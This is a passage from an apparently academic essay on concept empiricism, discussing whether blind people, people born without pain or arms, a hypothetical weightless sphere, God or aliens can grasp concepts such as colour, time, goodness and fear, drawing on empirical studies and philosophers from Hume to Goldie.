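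In the 2021 results, blind people gave causal explanations about colour, which people don't usually produce from facts they have only memorized. This counts against some researchers' conclusion that a blind person's knowledge of colour is merely stipulated, like a date learnt for an exam. Colour may just come to mind less readily for someone who has never seen it.

Kim and colleagues' 2019 study of what blind and sighted people know about animals' appearance gives the most detailed picture of the differences. Twenty adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, skin texture and colour. A further 35 sighted people took part online for comparison. The blind and sighted groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. The sighted participants grouped polar bears with sheep and swans because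 all of them are white, and pigs with flamingos because they are pink. The blind participants did not form these colour groups and agreed little with one another about colour.

The blind participants' errors suggest how they reached their answers. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 45% said that rhinos do, as one might infer from knowing that most mammals do. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

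Kim and colleagues argue that blind people work out how animals look mainly from what kind of animal they are, rather than by remembering descriptions. Sighted people found colour by far the easiest of the three properties to put into words, so blind people who relied on descriptions should have done best on colour, but they did worst on it. This argument assumes that people mention the colours they can easily describe. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) disputed this in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, a reply based on analyses of large collections of text. Sighted people may rarely say that an elephant is grey, since other sighted people can see that it is. If so, blind people scored low on colour partly because they had seldom heard animals' colours mentioned. Kim and colleagues also allow that Locke may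 have been right that someone who has felt round objects can learn the shape of an unfamiliar thing from a description, whereas a description of its colour gives a blind person no remembered colour to attach the word to.

Comparisons that use animals may exaggerate the gap between blind and sighted people's concepts. People who have had little contact with a kind of thing will know less about it for reasons beyond missing information about its colour or shape. The blind participants rated animals as less familiar overall, and they differed from the sighted even when sorting animals by diet, which has little to do with appearance. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports another comparison, in which blind and sighted people's similarity judgments shared 87% of their variance for verbs describing actions of the mouth, but only 47% for mammals and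 37% for birds.

Two studies from 2025 looked at sensory associations less directly. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers rated from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience each of 100 things through sight, touch and other senses. Twelve of the blind participants were born blind, and the others had lost their sight by the age of five. The average rating for sight was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, but the difference was not reliable. The blind group gave touch higher ratings than the sighted group did, with an average of 3.35 against 2.74.

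The averages hide some disagreement about individual words. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.94 for smell but only 0.55 for sight. Blind participants rated kerosene as more visual than sighted participants did, and perfume as less visual, possibly because they don't see the bottles. The researchers asked how "people" experience things because they assumed blind participants would answer 0 for sight if asked about their own experience. The ratings therefore measured what blind people know about a world full of sighted people, and their own associations could be quite different. When other researchers asked how far "you" can experience things by hearing, deaf participants gave lower ratings than hearing participants did.

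Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, tested an idea from theories of grounded cognition by measuring memory instead of collecting ratings. In their study, 25 blind adults, 19 of them blind from birth, and 25 sighted adults memorized phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar". They learnt some phrases with their hands resting on a table and others with their hands behind their backs. Earlier work had found that keeping the hands behind the back makes phrases about manual actions harder to remember, presumably because it interferes with imagining the action. Dutriaux and Bottini expected this posture to make phrases about seeing harder to remember too, but only for blind people, who explore objects with their hands.

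Holding their hands behind their backs made action phrases harder to recall for both groups and affected phrases about seeing only in the blind group, as predicted. But it improved the blind participants' recall of those phrases, when it had been expected to impair it. The difference between the groups suggests that blind and sighted people may store the meaning of "see" differently, even though they use the verb in much the same way. Because the effect was in the opposite direction from the one predicted, the result needs to be replicated before it is given much weight.

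Colour-blind people are an intermediate case, since they see some colours but confuse others. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) asked 64 men with red-green colour blindness and 66 other men to match 12 colours with 20 emotions. The two groups' associations correlated at 0.82 when the men read the names of colours and at 0.80 when they saw patches of colour, and the severity of colour blindness made no difference. The colour-blind men could have learned many of these links from expressions such as "seeing red". Seeing the colours still had a small effect, since the men with ordinary colour vision chose more similar emotions for a colour's name and its patch.

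### Judging a pain one has never felt

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition present from birth, feel no pain when they burn or cut themselves or break a bone. Unlike patients with pain asymbolia, they never had a period when pain hurt and they could learn the word from it.

In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues published a study of twelve people born unable to feel pain. The patients rated how painful imaginary situations described to them would be, and judged from facial expressions how much pain other people were in. In both tasks, their judgments were very similar to those of people who feel pain normally. They evidently knew which injuries hurt and what a person in pain looks like.

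The patients then watched video clips of people being injured who showed no visible or audible reaction. They gave lower and more variable ratings than the comparison group, and the clips upset them less. A general habit of choosing low numbers doesn't explain the difference, because they had rated the described injuries normally. Someone who has stubbed a toe can wince at seeing another person do it, but the patients had to judge from what they had been told about injuries, and the clips gave them few clues.

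Among the patients, those who scored higher on a measure of emotional empathy gave higher ratings of other people's pain. Danziger and colleagues found no such link in the comparison group. One interpretation is that people who have felt pain can rely on their own experience of being hurt, while those who haven't must rely on a more general concern for others. The study had only twelve patients, so the link could be weaker than it looked, but it suggests people may have more than one way to recognize pain.

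For both colour and pain, people without the experience did well on new cases when they could reason their way to the answer, as with the spiky green gem. They did worse when the answer depended on how a particular thing looks or feels and nobody had told them. A blind person can work out that two stop signs should match, but can't deduce that flamingos are pink from the fact that they are birds. Similarly, someone who knows only that injuries hurt can't work out how much a particular blow to the shin hurts. The felt grasp is therefore of some practical use to people who have the relevant sense, because it gives them answers that others must get from testimony.

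### Matching answers and missing experiences

People blind from birth can also learn most of what Mary knows before her release. Bedny and Saxe (2012), in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, go further and conclude that sensory experience has only a "modest" effect on concepts. That conclusion is well supported if concepts are what people use to sort, infer and explain. A concept empiricist would say that these tasks leave out the sensory part of the concept, which is the part in dispute.

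Better versions of the same tasks would not settle this. Bedny and colleagues quote a warning from the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman that similarity judgments do not reveal what the experience itself is like. Someone can know that orange lies between red and yellow without having seen any of them, just as one can know the order of stations on a railway line without having visited them. Two groups could therefore agree about every such relation even if only one had ever seen the colours.

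Brain imaging gives some reason to think that the groups reach their matching answers differently. Dutriaux and Bottini cite two studies in which a region of the visual cortex that processes colour encoded the similarity of colours in sighted people but not in blind people. In blind people, only regions associated with more abstract knowledge did so. According to *Consensus Paper*, sighted people have this abstract knowledge as well as the sensory kind. This fits the division between detached understanding and felt grasp, but a scan cannot show whether the sensory part belongs to the concept or only accompanies it.

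These participants also had much in common with the people they were compared with. A blind person who explains why stop signs are red knows what danger is and has probably been frightened by traffic. Blind people grow up among sighted relatives who talk about colour. People who cannot feel pain have usually been sad, afraid and ill, and have had parents who warned them about hot stoves. If Danziger's more empathic patients did use concern for others to make up for never having felt pain, they could do so because they had other human feelings to draw on.

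## Whether the shape and movement of the body enter abstract concepts

Colour and pain each depend on one kind of sensation, so it is easy to see what someone without that sensation might be missing. Many psychologists and linguists think that people understand concepts such as more, time and good partly through the way their bodies stand, move and handle things, although these concepts do not seem to depend on any sense. If they are right, a rational being with a different body might lack part of the human concept of time as well as the look of red.

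Grounded cognition is a family of theories on which people think partly with the systems they use to perceive, act and feel. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou developed it into an account of what happens when someone thinks of a thing. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson developed an account of how people understand things they can't perceive.

### Re-running perception and action

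*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) summarises Barsalou's 1999 theory. Someone using a hammer attends to some aspects of the experience, such as the hammer's weight or the sound of the blow. Her brain keeps a record of those aspects, and records from related experiences collect in what Barsalou called a simulator. When she later thinks about hammers, the simulator re-uses some of the perceptual and motor processes that were active when she handled one. Which processes it re-uses depends partly on her situation, so she may simulate the hammer's weight when packing a toolbox and its swing when hanging a picture.

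People construct a simulation when they need it rather than replaying a memory, so they can think about dragons without having seen one. Brain scans are consistent with such simulation. According to *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023), reading "kick", "pick" or "lick" increases activity in the areas that control the foot, hand or mouth, respectively.

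On this account, a being without hands could still think about hammers, but it would have to simulate how they look or sound instead of how they feel to swing.

### Abstract ideas built from bodily ones

Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, argued that people get a few concepts directly from experience, including up, in, object and eating, and understand most abstract concepts in terms of these. One of their examples is the metaphor "more is up". When someone pours water into a glass or adds books to a pile, the top rises. After seeing this many times, people come to think of quantity as height, and they say that prices rise and incomes fall.

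People also draw inferences from such metaphors. Someone who thinks of time as money will think of it as something they can spend, waste or run out of.

The link between time and motion may come from walking. People usually walk the way they face, so the places they have passed lie behind them and the places they will reach lie ahead. Speakers of many languages likewise put the past behind them and the future in front. Körner and colleagues describe a survey of 97 signs for concepts of time in Uruguayan Sign Language. Signs that locate a time relative to the present, such as "today" and "future", used the front-back axis more often than the up-down or left-right axes.

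Metaphors that use the same direction can come from different experiences. Lakoff and Johnson trace "control is up" to fights, in which the winner usually ends up on top, and to parents, who are much bigger than the infants they control. They trace "happy is up" to the upright posture of cheerful people. An abstract concept can also have several metaphors that don't fit together. People speak of ideas as plants that bear fruit, food that is hard to digest and blades that cut an argument to pieces. A being that never ate would lose the food metaphor and keep the others.

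Lakoff and Johnson thought most metaphors depend on culture as well as the body. Speakers of Aymara, a language of the Andes, put the future behind them and the past in front, and Mandarin speakers can put the past above and the future below, as *Distributed embodiment of metaphorical hope in hand, head, and eyebrow gestures* reports. These speakers have the same kind of body as English speakers, so the human body alone doesn't determine how people picture time.

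### A sphere without weight

Suppose a rational being is a sphere floating far from any planet. It has no weight, feet or front, and it sees equally well in all directions. It hears a human say that the price of bread has gone up.

Nothing in the sphere's life connects "more" with "up". When it adds sticky pebbles to a clump, the clump grows in every direction. If Lakoff and Johnson are right about where metaphors come from, the sphere would probably connect "more" with "outward" and say that the price of bread had swelled. Humans would understand this easily, since they also talk about swelling budgets.

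Körner and colleagues separate associations that come from the physical world from those that come from a creature's own body. They put "more is up" in the first group, because solid objects can't pass through one another and so pile up. A spherical being on a planet would see piles rise, but a human raised in weightlessness would not, so this association depends little on body shape. "Happy is up", however, requires a posture, which a sphere doesn't have. The sphere might also connect control with surrounding an opponent rather than being on top of one.

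A spherical being has no front, so it has no reason to think of the past as behind it. But it can watch objects approach and move away, so it might think of future events as approaching from any side.

The sphere can still understand the remark about bread. It can count coins, so it knows what it means for a loaf to cost more. If someone explains that heaps on planets grow away from the ground, it can also work out what people mean when they say prices soared or hit the floor. Lakoff and Johnson would object that nobody can comprehend a metaphor independently of the experience behind it. But people understand one of their own examples, "running out of steam", without ever having operated a steam engine, so hearing about the experience seems to be enough in some cases.

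The sphere would still understand the connection between more and up only as a fact it had learnt about humans, not as something directly meaningful to it. It might also be slow to extend the metaphors. If a film director seated a pompous king on a very low stool, a human audience would see the joke immediately, while the sphere would have to work it out.

### Three claims about simulation

The claim that the body takes part in thinking can mean very different things. Bodily simulation may be necessary, so that a thinker who can't run the simulation can't have the concept. It may only contribute, making thought faster or more accurate in those who can do it. Or it may merely accompany thought, as a by-product that doesn't affect understanding.

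A brain scan can't distinguish between these claims, because all three are consistent with the foot area becoming active when someone reads "kick". Many reaction-time experiments have the same weakness. Ostarek and Bottini give an example in which people read about an eagle in the sky and then recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread. The readers may have simulated the sight of the bird, or they may have inferred from the sentence that its wings were spread, without simulating anything.

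A person who clearly has a concept but can't run the simulation would show that simulation isn't necessary for having the concept. To test whether simulation contributes, researchers have to interfere with it in people who normally use it. If their thinking gets slower or less accurate, simulation was contributing, and if nothing changes, it was probably a by-product.

### People born without arms

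Some theorists have proposed that people recognise what someone else is doing by covertly imitating the movement in their own motor system. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) compared eight people born without upper limbs, or with severely shortened ones, with 27 people with typical bodies. The eight had never made ordinary arm movements, so they presumably could not imitate them covertly.

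The participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing a guitar. The first clip of each action lasted a third of a second, and each of the next 13 was slightly longer than the one before. The group born without typical arms had never made these movements, but they needed no more clips than the comparison group to name an action (a median of 4.3, against 4.7).

People without typical arms did worse when the image was poor. In another experiment, participants saw only 12 points of light marking an actor's head and main joints. For 20 arm actions, such as playing the violin, the median score was 10 in the group without typical arms and 14 in the comparison group. For 20 actions that depended on other parts of the body, such as walking backwards, the medians were 18 and 17. These figures exclude one participant who also lacked legs and did poorly on both kinds of action. Both groups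 recognised nearly all the arm actions in ordinary video, so the actions were familiar to them.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded from an earlier study of five of these people that vision alone could be enough even for such poor images. After testing three more, they concluded that covert imitation helps people recognise actions that are hard to make out. That supports the claim that simulation contributes without being necessary. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* describes people born with facial paralysis who recognise expressions efficiently, which also suggests that simulation is not necessary.

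People who grow up without a limb do worse on some tasks involving hands, though they still know what a hand is. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether a pictured hand was a left or a right one. People born with one hand made more errors than both two-handed people and people who had lost a hand. People born without arms are also worse at remembering a hand posture for a few seconds.

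The participants had also spent their lives watching other people use their arms. Ostarek and Bottini point out that the participants might simulate how an action looks instead of how it feels to perform. The results therefore count against the need for motor simulation but not against the need for simulation of some kind. To argue that no simulation is strictly necessary, Ostarek and Bottini rely on colour, which people can experience only by sight. They think this conclusion is reasonable because some people born blind have knowledge of colour.

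### Handing over a pen

The action-sentence effect was for years one of the best-known pieces of evidence that people use their motor system to understand language. In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked 35 people whether sentences such as "Art handed you the pen" made sense. Participants answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body, and they were faster when the movement matched the direction of the action in the sentence. The effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time. *Spatial and Motor Aspects in the "Action-Sentence Compatibility Effect"* reports that it also appeared for abstract sentences, which suggested that the motor system might help people understand more than physical actions.

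*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect again in 18 laboratories, with 1,278 people after exclusions. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. Participants heard each sentence through headphones while holding down a key in the middle of a keyboard turned sideways. If the sentence made sense, they released the key and pressed one nearer to them or farther away. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat an effect below 50 milliseconds as too small to support the theory. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero.

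Morey and colleagues used a later version of the task, so their result counts most directly against that version. But they also cite nine experiments by another researcher, eight of which failed to produce the effect, including two that closely copied the original. Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret. *Sentence-based mental simulations* notes that participants may have reacted to the last words they read, such as "to you", rather than to the meaning of the whole sentence.

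People can also understand a word without any detectable effect on their movements. *The limits of automatic sensorimotor processing during word processing* describes four experiments with made-up words for things the participants had never encountered. The participants understood the words and associated them with high or low positions, but the words did not affect their upward or downward movements. Simulation might still have taken place but been too weak or brief to affect a movement.

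In 2008 Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza had already raised an objection that would apply even if every such experiment had succeeded. They argued that motor activity might spread from a concept after someone has understood the word. Seeing a picture of a dog brings the sound of the word "dog" to mind, but nobody needs the sound to recognise the dog. When people born without arms watch hand actions, brain scans show activity in the areas they use for actions with their own feet and mouths. A foot can't copy the posture of a hand, so Vannuscorps and Caramazza infer that this activity comes after recognition.

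Mahon and Caramazza held that concepts are stored in an amodal form, meaning one that belongs to no particular sense, but that the body is still relevant because concepts are connected to the systems for perception and action. A rational being without those connections would still have the concept, but it would be "isolated" or "impoverished", lacking some of what a human brings to it.

The best evidence against the claim that simulation is only a by-product comes from interference experiments, which Mahon and Caramazza had recommended as a stronger test. Ostarek and Bottini describe one in which 205 people decided whether words named living things while also doing a visual task with meaningless shapes. The visual task interfered more with words for things people have more visual experience of. In a similar experiment with 198 people, a hand task interfered more with words for things people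 have more experience handling. Visual noise also made people worse at judging whether a table is round, but not at judging whether it is furniture. If simulation were only a by-product, disturbing it should not have affected these judgments. Ostarek and Bottini reject the by-product claim, mainly because of the visual experiments.

The case is weaker for movement. Vannuscorps and Caramazza note that moving a hand also activates visual areas, so a hand task may disturb more than motor simulation. Magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex has sometimes made people process action words faster, sometimes slower, and sometimes had no effect on their speed. In one experiment, visual noise interfered more with concrete words than with abstract ones. The best evidence that simulation contributes to understanding therefore concerns concrete concepts like table rather than abstract ones like time.

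### Where left-handers put the good animal

Handedness offers more direct evidence about an abstract concept, goodness. In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Casasanto told participants that a cartoon character loved zebras and hated pandas, or the reverse. Participants saw the character from above, with a box on either side of him, and drew the animal he loved in the box that they thought best represented good things. Right-handers tended to choose the box on the right, and left-handers the box on the left.

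*Spatial metaphors and the design of everyday things* attributes this to the ease of using the dominant hand. People tend to like what they can do easily, so they come to associate good with their dominant side. Culture alone doesn't explain the pattern, because left-handers also grow up with phrases such as "my right-hand man". In Casasanto's other tasks, left- and right-handers also tended to favour the product or job applicant described on their dominant side. *Specific to Whose Body?* adds that the pattern persists when people answer aloud and appears in children as young as five.

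This finding replicated much better than the action-sentence effect. In *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024) repeated the task with 2,222 people in 12 countries, who wrote or typed the animals' initials instead of drawing them. Of the 2,068 right-handers, 61% put the good animal on the right, while 58% of the 154 left-handers put it on the left. The odds of choosing the right were about twice as high for right-handers as for left-handers.

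Yamada and colleagues conclude that culture had little influence on the pattern. But 56% of the right-handers in Iran put the good animal on the left. Most countries' samples also had fewer than 20 left-handers, so the study could easily have missed differences between countries.

*Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* infers from Casasanto's experiments that abstract concepts "must, in some way, be tied to sensorimotor processes". That may be true if "tied" only means that people associate good with a side. But about 40% of each group chose the other box, and they still had the concept of good. The bodily difference Casasanto found affects how people think about good but doesn't stop them from sharing the concept.

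The explanation in terms of ease also predicts that the association will change if someone's ability to use her hands changes. A right-hander who injured her right hand might start to favour the left box. She would have a new association, but nobody would say she had lost her old concept of good.

### The missing premise

*The Embodied Mind* observes that reasoning with a concept requires neural structures, and concludes that "the architecture of your brain's neural networks determines what concepts you have". The observation is plausible for humans, but it doesn't show that only one architecture can support a given concept. People can add with either an abacus or a pocket calculator, even though the two work in very different ways.

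The argument that a being with another body could not have human concepts has a similar gap. The evidence shows at most that human bodies influence how people process a concept. The conclusion also requires that the bodily process be part of what makes it that concept, and that nothing else could take its place.

Research on negation suggests that the body can influence how people process a concept without being necessary for understanding it. When people read a negative sentence about a hand action, their motor areas are less active than when they read the affirmative version. *Consensus Paper* also cites evidence that understanding negative sentences involves the mechanisms people use to hold back a movement. But a rational being that could not move, and so had never held back a movement, could surely understand "not" well enough to notice that it was not raining.

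People also draw on several sources to understand abstract concepts. *Consensus Paper* lists perception, movement, emotion, language, social interaction and the sense of the body's inner state. Concepts of quantity, space and time rely more on perception and movement, while emotional concepts rely more on the inner sense. A being without human limbs might therefore understand some abstract concepts through other sources, but a being that lacked most of these sources would be at a much greater disadvantage than someone born without arms.

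Defenders of the missing premise could say that the metaphors are part of the concepts. The human concept of time would then include time's movement from front to back, and the sphere, which has no front, could not have that concept. But English and Aymara speakers would then have different concepts of time too. The sphere would differ from humans only in degree, which is a weaker claim than saying it could never have the human concept.

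The missing premise is most plausible for concepts of bodily feelings, such as the heaviness of a load. A person who speaks of a heavy responsibility has carried things and knows how it feels to want to put them down. The sphere has never carried anything, but massive objects resist a push even in weightlessness, so it may know the effort of moving them. A mind without a body would not have even that experience to start from.

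## Concepts of fear and revenge in a being that never feels them

A rational being could have a body just like a human one and still never feel fear or want revenge. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), would have denied that it could form an idea of either feeling. Hume called experiences such as seeing, hearing, loving and hating "impressions", and he called their fainter versions in memory and thought "ideas". He held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, a claim now known as the copy principle. People can combine simple ideas in new ways, so someone who has seen gold and a mountain can think of a golden mountain. Hume thought that people form even the idea of God this way, by taking the wisdom and goodness they find in their own minds and enlarging them without limit.

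The copy principle is the classic form of concept empiricism. Hume supported it with examples of people who lack an impression. A blind man has no notion of colours, a deaf man of sounds, or someone who has never tasted wine of its taste. The blind or deaf man would acquire the missing ideas if he gained the missing sense. Hume knew of hardly anyone who completely lacked a human passion, but he thought differences of character had a similar, weaker effect. A mild-mannered man cannot form an idea of lasting revenge or cruelty, and a selfish person cannot easily conceive of great friendship. Hume added that, for the same reason, other beings may have senses that humans have no conception of.

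The blind participants in the colour studies clearly had some notion of colour, since they could explain why two stop signs match. Hume could reply that what he means by an idea is a faint copy of an experience, and that nobody gets an idea of colour by learning what stop signs are for. On that reading, the copy principle applies only to the felt grasp of a concept, and a being that never feels fear could still have a detached understanding of fear.

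The mild man is a less convincing example than the blind man. He has presumably been wronged and stayed angry for an afternoon, and he can learn what revenge involves from a description. An avenger wants a particular person to suffer for something that person did, and often wants the victim to know why. The mild man could follow the plot of *Hamlet*. He might not see why anyone would wreck his own life to get even, but that would mean he lacks the desire for revenge more than the concept of it. A being that had never resented anything could learn the same description, but it would have no past anger to relate it to.

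### The missing shade of blue

Hume himself described a case in which someone forms a simple idea without the matching impression. A man has seen every shade of blue except one. If the other shades are laid out in front of him from darkest to lightest, he will notice a gap where the missing one belongs. Hume thought the man could fill the gap from his imagination. Hume admitted that this was an exception to the copy principle but considered the case too unusual to justify giving up the principle.

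Hume's exception, the missing shade of blue, matters more for feelings than he allowed, because a being that lacks one feeling may well have others like it. The man who imagines the missing shade knows the shades on both sides of it, whereas the mild man knows only the weaker forms of anger and has to imagine one stronger than any he has felt. He could easily get this wrong, as someone who had only ever been pleasantly warm might misjudge what it is like to be burnt.

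Fear is hard to locate among other feelings. A being might know pain, surprise and disgust but have no reason to think that fear lies between any two of them, and feelings may not form a series at all.

### Whether an all-powerful being could understand fear

In 1978 the philosopher David Blumenfeld applied concept empiricism to a mind far greater than a human one. His target was God as the medieval theologian Anselm conceived him, a being that is necessarily all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. The argument, as Nagasawa (2003), in *Divine Omniscience and Experience*, presents it, has three premises and a conclusion:

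1. Anyone who fully comprehends the concepts of fear, frustration and despair has actually felt fear, frustration and despair.
2. An all-knowing being fully comprehends every concept.
3. A necessarily all-powerful being cannot feel fear, frustration or despair.
4. Therefore, no being is both all-knowing and necessarily all-powerful.

The third premise rests on the idea that these feelings involve weakness. An all-powerful being has nothing to fear because nothing can harm it, and no cause for frustration because nothing can stop it from getting what it wants. People sometimes fear things they know to be harmless, such as moths, but that is a weakness too.

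Most of the dispute is about the first premise, which is concept empiricism restricted to three concepts. Nagasawa points out that this premise has to be a necessary truth. If it were only a fact about how minds happen to work, an all-powerful being could change that fact and come to understand fear without feeling it. A visitor from another planet cannot change the laws of nature, so an argument about the visitor needs only the weaker premise that, under those laws, no mind can fully understand fear without having felt it.

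A parallel argument applies to revenge. A perfectly good being cannot have an evil desire, so it cannot know what having one is like. If wanting revenge is evil and God is perfectly good, God cannot fully understand revenge. A believer might question the example because the Bible describes God as taking vengeance, but the argument works equally well with spite.

Nagasawa later restated the argument about fear in terms of truths. In this version, God knows every truth he can know, but these are not all the truths, so there are truths God cannot know. In *God and Phenomenal Consciousness*, a review of the book containing this version, Meixner (2008) objects that if God knows any truths, then God exists, so the argument cannot show that he doesn't. Meixner avoids a similar problem in Jackson's story of Mary by asking only what would be true if such a person existed. The same approach works for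 a fearless Martian, since we can ask what it would understand without showing that one exists.

### Three ways round the argument

Torin Alter, one of the philosophers who argued that deference does not give Mary mastery, answered Blumenfeld in the journal Faith and Philosophy (2002). He first suggests that God can perceive what goes on in human minds. If a woman silently dwells on her fear while praying, God can perceive the feeling and so learn what fear is. On this account, God could not learn this way until a frightened creature existed, but Alter replies that God could have created one at the first instant of the universe.

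Nagasawa objects that many theologians deny God can share human feelings, especially suffering. Even if he can, his knowledge of fear would depend on his creatures, whereas theists have traditionally held that God depends on nothing outside himself. Frightened creatures might also never have existed, and God would then have lacked this knowledge, but Anselm's God is all-knowing by necessity.

Alter also suggests that God, without ever being afraid, might know the feelings that accompany fear or partly make it up, and work out what they would be like in combination. Nagasawa doubts that these feelings are components of fear, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether states like fear can be broken down into components. He adds that most theists would reject the suggestion anyway, because they deny that God works things out. Thomas Aquinas held that God sees everything at once, without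 moving from one thought to the next.

Alter's third suggestion involves false memories. Suppose a woman has never seen red, and while she sleeps a surgeon puts her brain into the state it would be in if she had. She wakes up knowing what it is like to see red. Alter thinks God could similarly give himself the memory trace of a fear he never felt. Nagasawa replies that God has no brain to alter. Alter also cannot assume that God could be in the state that fear would have left behind, because that takes for granted that God could have been afraid, which Blumenfeld denies.

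Nagasawa also argues that a false memory seems to involve a false belief about the past, and an all-knowing being has no false beliefs. Alter had anticipated this objection and pointed out that God would know the memory did not come from a real experience. Nagasawa answers that someone can know that a belief is false and still hold it. This is not very persuasive, because people who know that the two lines in an optical illusion are equal still see them as unequal without believing it, and God could likewise have a false memory without believing it.

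### Replies that also apply to finite minds

Most of Nagasawa's objections depend on doctrines about God that don't apply to a visitor from another planet, which can learn from other creatures, reason step by step and have false beliefs without ceasing to be the kind of being it is. Only two still apply: his doubt about the components of fear and his point that a memory trace requires a brain or something like one.

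For a thinker with a nervous system, the surgeon's operation is a strong objection to the first premise. The woman has never seen red, but she has everything she would have had if she had seen it the day before. Nagasawa notes that Jackson rejects concept empiricism for this reason. A concept empiricist can respond by requiring only that the thinker be in the state the experience would have left, whatever caused it. This weaker requirement doesn't help most aliens, because they lack the capacity for the feeling as well as the experience. If nothing in an alien's nervous system corresponds to human fear, the surgeon has no state to copy. The surgeon might build the missing part, but the alien could then feel fear and would no longer be the being in question. Nagasawa's objection applies to a mind with no body as much as to God, because the surgeon would have nothing to operate on.

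Whether a finite mind could assemble fear from its parts depends on what the parts are. Plausible candidates include an expectation of harm, a wish to avoid it and a pounding heart, but a person can have all three without being afraid. A runner crossing the finish line, for example, may have a pounding heart, expect sore knees the next day and wish she could avoid them. Either the list is incomplete or the parts have to combine in a particular way, so an alien that knew each part separately would have to guess at the whole. A bodiless mind would be worse off, because it would never have felt a pounding heart.

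Perceiving someone else's fear raises a problem independent of theology. If an alien perceives a woman's fear so completely that it becomes afraid too, it has experienced fear, and the first premise stands. If it only registers that she is afraid, it is in the same position as the Martian who reads brains. Alter needs a case in between, where the alien learns exactly how the fear feels without being frightened. People who remember a nightmare the next morning are in roughly that position, but they have already felt the fear.

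### Irene on the ice

The philosopher Peter Goldie made a similar case about an ordinary human being in *Emotions, feelings and intentionality* (2002). He imagined Irene, a scientist who studies ice and whose upbringing was so sheltered that she has never felt fear. She knows all the dangers of walking on ice, so she can correctly judge that a frozen lake is dangerous. She also knows that people in danger usually feel afraid, and that fear makes them try to get away. One day she is out on the ice and feels fear for the first time.

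Goldie held that Irene now understands the danger of the ice in a new way. He distinguished bodily feelings, which are directed at the condition of one's own body, from "feelings towards", which are directed at the object of the emotion. On his account, Irene's feeling towards the ice is itself a way of thinking about it, rather than her old thought with a feeling added. He compared the change to suddenly seeing a hidden shape in a drawing.

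Irene seems to have had the concept of danger before she felt fear, because she could already apply it and reason with it. Goldie himself did not want to say that she ends up with two separate concepts. She also already had a reason to stay off thin ice, since a person can prefer not to drown without ever having been afraid. Fear may get her off the ice faster, but she gains more than a motive because she also learns what fear is like. Goldie argued that she can now imagine from the inside what other frightened people feel. If he is right, she gains a way of thinking, but it is still unclear how much this changes her understanding of danger.

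Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, argues that Goldie overstates the change, partly because he mixes up two comparisons. The first is between thinking that the ice is dangerous while afraid and thinking so while calm. The philosopher Michael Brady had objected to Goldie that these thoughts do not differ in content. A calm person thinks the ice merits a feeling she has had before, and a frightened person thinks it merits the feeling she is having now. Blaiklock agrees, but points out that this does not apply to Irene, who has never had the feeling. The second comparison, which is the relevant one for her, is between how she thinks about danger before and after she first feels fear.

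Irene may gain the ability to identify dangerous things by being afraid of them. This could be useful, because fear draws attention to what matters, such as a crack in the ice. But it is also unreliable, since people fear harmless spiders and feel calm while driving too fast. Irene would still need her scientific knowledge to check her feelings. Blaiklock therefore thinks the new ability exists alongside her old understanding without changing it.

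When Irene first feels fear on the ice, she also learns what the feeling that danger merits is like. Blaiklock accepts that this adds to her understanding of danger but denies that Goldie has shown that it transforms it. If fear felt the way shame does, Irene would have discovered that feeling instead, and as far as Goldie's account goes, the rest of her understanding of danger would have been the same. The feeling therefore seems to be an addition to her earlier thought, which is the view Goldie wanted to reject. Goldie could reply that the two feelings are not interchangeable, because shame makes people want to hide, which doesn't help on thin ice. He would then have to explain how the feeling of fear makes sense of the urge to get away, and Blaiklock thinks he says too little about why danger merits fear.

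A new experience adds more to someone's grasp of some concepts than of others. Blaiklock imagines Harriet, who has read everything about gold and then sees some for the first time. She learns what it looks like, but many other things look like gold, so she will still rely mostly on what she has read. Nobody has ever seen copernicium, an unstable synthetic element, but chemists' understanding of it doesn't seem deficient for that reason. Blaiklock suggests that emotional experience matters more to concepts such as danger than seeing gold does to the concept of gold, but less than seeing red does to the concept of red.

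Using danger as the example also makes it harder to argue that a being must feel fear to grasp such concepts. One can define "dangerous" as "likely to cause damage" without mentioning fear, and an alien that was never afraid could use this definition to rank hazards better than most people do. "Fearsome" is more closely tied to the emotion, because a thing is fearsome only if fear is an appropriate response to it. A fearless being would therefore have more trouble with "fearsome" than with "dangerous", and the most trouble with "fear" itself.

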